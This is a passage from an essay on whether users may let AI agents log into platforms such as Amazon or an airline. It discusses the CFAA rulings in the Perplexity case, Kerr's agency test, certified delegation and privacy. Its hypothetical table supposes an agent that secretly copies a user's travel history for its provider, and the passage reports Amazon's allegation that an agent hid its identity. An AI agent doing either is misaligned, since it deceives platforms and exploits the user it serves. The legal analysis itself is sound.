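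This advice makes sense after the ruling, but the result is strange. Suppose Maya gives the same instruction to two agents, one running in her browser and the other on its provider's servers. Both log in to her airline account and buy the same $380 ticket. The browser agent's provider is probably not violating the CFAA, but the server agent's provider may be if the airline has told it to stay away. It is hard to see why the airline or Maya should care which computer sent the order.

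A footnote adds that the outcome doesn't affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. If Maya has agreed to airline terms that ban AI agents, she has a duty to the airline not to use one, and so lacks even the privilege in the first row of the table. The airline would struggle to prove much of a loss, since it sold her a seat at its own price. It would more likely close her account, and she could lose the miles in it if the terms allow that. Platforms also usually reserve the power to change their terms, so they could later ban agents they now allow.

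Unlike its customers, the provider may never have agreed to the platform's terms. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn profiles, won an important CFAA ruling in the Ninth Circuit. But a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against it, according to Ropes & Gray. To win on the same ground, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had accepted its terms. Otherwise it would need another claim, for example that Perplexity wrongfully induces customers to break their agreements with Amazon.

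McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision as better law than the injunction. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on the same page, is more worried about its effect on users. If Perplexity isn't accessing Amazon, its customers are, and Amazon might sue them instead. Goldman also recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, which by his account supplied ticket brokers with software for grabbing scarce tickets. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, perhaps Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers. He finds no easy answer, because nobody wants to read every website's terms before visiting it, but Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and the law often enforces a clear refusal.

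Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt and left the August ruling in place. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) says the ruling "allows Perplexity to shop on Amazon.com", which is accurate if "allows" means that no injunction forbids it. Concluding that Amazon has to let the Assistant in would be Lindley's mistake.

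On September 20, Amazon began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). A popup told Muse's users that an unauthorized agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon might also revive the CFAA claim if it could show that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's directly, because the August ruling depended on their not doing so.

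An Amazon spokesperson said shopping agents are like food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Amazon already has the claim it wants. California restaurants have such a claim under a law passed in 2020, which stops delivery apps from taking orders for restaurants that haven't agreed to it. Delivery apps also list restaurants in their own catalogs, whereas Muse and Comet help existing Amazon customers use their own accounts.

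### Kerr's test

*Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), by the law professor Orin Kerr, proposes a different approach. When an account holder gives someone else a password, that person's access is authorized if they are acting as the account holder's agent, but not if they use the account for their own purposes. For an AI agent, "that person" would have to be the provider, since software isn't a legal agent.

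Kerr and the Ninth Circuit would both protect an ordinary purchase through Comet, but their tests give different results in other cases. The table applies each test to Maya and her airline.

| What happens | Who accesses the account? (Ninth Circuit) | Is the provider acting for Maya? (Kerr) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, in Maya's browser, buys the $380 ticket. | Maya | Yes, so the access is authorized. |
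| The agent, on the provider's servers, buys the same ticket. | Possibly the provider | Yes, so the access is authorized. |
| The agent, in Maya's browser, secretly copies her travel history for the provider's own use. | Perhaps still Maya | No, so the access is unauthorized. |
| The agent, in Maya's browser, mistakenly buys the $620 ticket. | Maya | Unclear. The provider was trying to do her job, but exceeded her instructions. |

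Kerr's test seems better on the second and third rows. It doesn't depend on which computer sends the order, and it catches a provider that uses Maya's login for its own benefit. But a court would have to find out what the provider was really doing, which isn't easy when the provider writes instructions that Maya never sees and may earn a commission on what she buys.

In Hohfeld's terms, Kerr's test gives Maya a power to authorize someone and, under computer trespass law, an immunity against the platform's veto, which conflicts with *Power Ventures*. The test also gives the platform no obvious way to make an agent's access unlawful on the ground that the agent is dangerous, which was the concern in the shotgun example. And it wouldn't oblige the airline to do anything, so the airline could keep blocking Maya's agent even though the agent could log in without breaking the law.

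### Giving users a claim

For Maya to have a claim that the airline admit her agent, someone has to create that claim. Zhang and Xu's *Delegation Rights*, which describes the conflict between users and platforms, compares three ways of deciding which agents get in. The platform can decide, the user can decide, or agents can be required to qualify first, which is called certified delegation.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters who decides. Suppose using an agent is worth $15 per order to Maya and costs the airline $6, because the agent ignores advertisements and offers of extra legroom. The agent is also insecure, which costs the airline's other customers $20 on average, for instance when criminals use it to get into their accounts. Certification would reduce this cost to $2, and the audits would cost $3 per order.

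- **The platform decides.** The airline would lose money by admitting any agent, safe or not, so it blocks them all. The total gain is $0.
- **The user decides.** Maya gains $15 and ignores everyone else's losses. The total is 15 − 6 − 20 = −$11.
- **Certified delegation.** The total is 15 − 6 − 2 − 3 = $4.

The ranking depends on the numbers. If agents were safe enough to cost other customers only $2, leaving the choice to Maya would produce 15 − 6 − 2 = $7, and certification would waste $3. The platform might also do better than the example suggests, because it could admit a safe agent for a fee. Maya could pay the airline $10 an order and still benefit. Zhang and Xu's simulations are also illustrative, so they can show how such results arise but not which arrangement would work best on Amazon.

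Europe already has something close to certified delegation for bank accounts. Under EU payment law, and the British regulations based on it, customers can let a licensed company see their balances or start payments from an online account. The company must identify itself to the bank and may use the data only for the service the customer asked for. The bank must give the company access, and can refuse only for objective reasons related to unauthorized or fraudulent access.

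These rules give the customer all four positions against the bank: a privilege of using the company, a power to authorize it, a claim that the bank not block it, and an immunity against a veto, except where there are signs of fraud. They also deal with Amazon's most convincing complaint, that the Assistant hid its identity. The company has to identify itself, and in return the bank can't block it for doing so.

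Amazon could reply that it isn't a bank. People can hardly live without a bank account, and switching banks is a nuisance, whereas anyone who wants an AI agent to buy batteries can send it to another shop. This is a good reason not to copy the rules for every website. The argument is weaker for a platform that is hard to avoid, or for the only airline that flies to Maya's town. Licensing would also be a heavy burden for someone who runs a free agent on a laptop, and could leave the market to a few large providers.

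The platform should not certify agents itself. Amazon, for example, develops its own shopping agents, so it would be judging its competitors. An independent body could set the security requirements, and the platform could suspend an agent that broke them, provided the platform gave evidence within a few days.

### When other people's privacy is at stake

Some accounts contain much more than the account holder's own information. In December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released an early version of an AI assistant, Doubao, that was built into a phone. It could operate other apps by reading the screen and tapping for the user. Some users had login problems with WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, after using the assistant with it, and ByteDance soon disabled the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no special action and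 that existing security measures might have been the cause.

Suppose Maya lets an agent read her messages to find out when her sister's wedding starts. She can waive her own claim to privacy, but the messages include a group chat in which her cousin shared news of a miscarriage, and Maya has no power to waive any claim the cousin has to privacy. Maya could have read the message to a human assistant, but that may make no difference to the cousin, because an assistant would probably forget it, whereas the agent's provider may store a screenshot.

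The platform therefore has a better reason to refuse an agent in a messaging app than in a shop. An airline account contains mostly Maya's own trips. Still, Tencent has its own AI assistant, and a company can use its users' privacy as an excuse to keep out a rival. One test is whether the platform applies the same rule to its own software. If Tencent's assistant may read the group chat and ByteDance's may not, the cousin's privacy is probably not the whole explanation.

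A narrower permission would often solve the problem. WeChat could let an agent send a message Maya has dictated, or search for a date in messages she selects, without showing the agent everything on the screen. The law could then limit her claim to this kind of access.

### What a statute would have to decide

Ropes & Gray see growing interest in U.S. federal and state legislation on AI agents, and the proposed AI AGENT Act is one example. A statute that gave Maya only a privilege to use an agent would protect her from a lawsuit, but the airline could still block the agent. If the statute gave her only a claim against blocking, the airline might be able to cancel her account instead, so the statute would also need to forbid the airline from punishing customers for using an agent.

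The statute would also have to override the airline's terms, since otherwise the airline could take back the permission with a new clause. That means giving Maya an immunity and the airline a disability. Legislators might reasonably make exceptions for an agent that places and cancels hundreds of bookings an hour, conceals what it is, or has been found insecure by a court or regulator. The airline would then have to prove that an exception applied, whereas today it can block Maya's agent without giving a reason.
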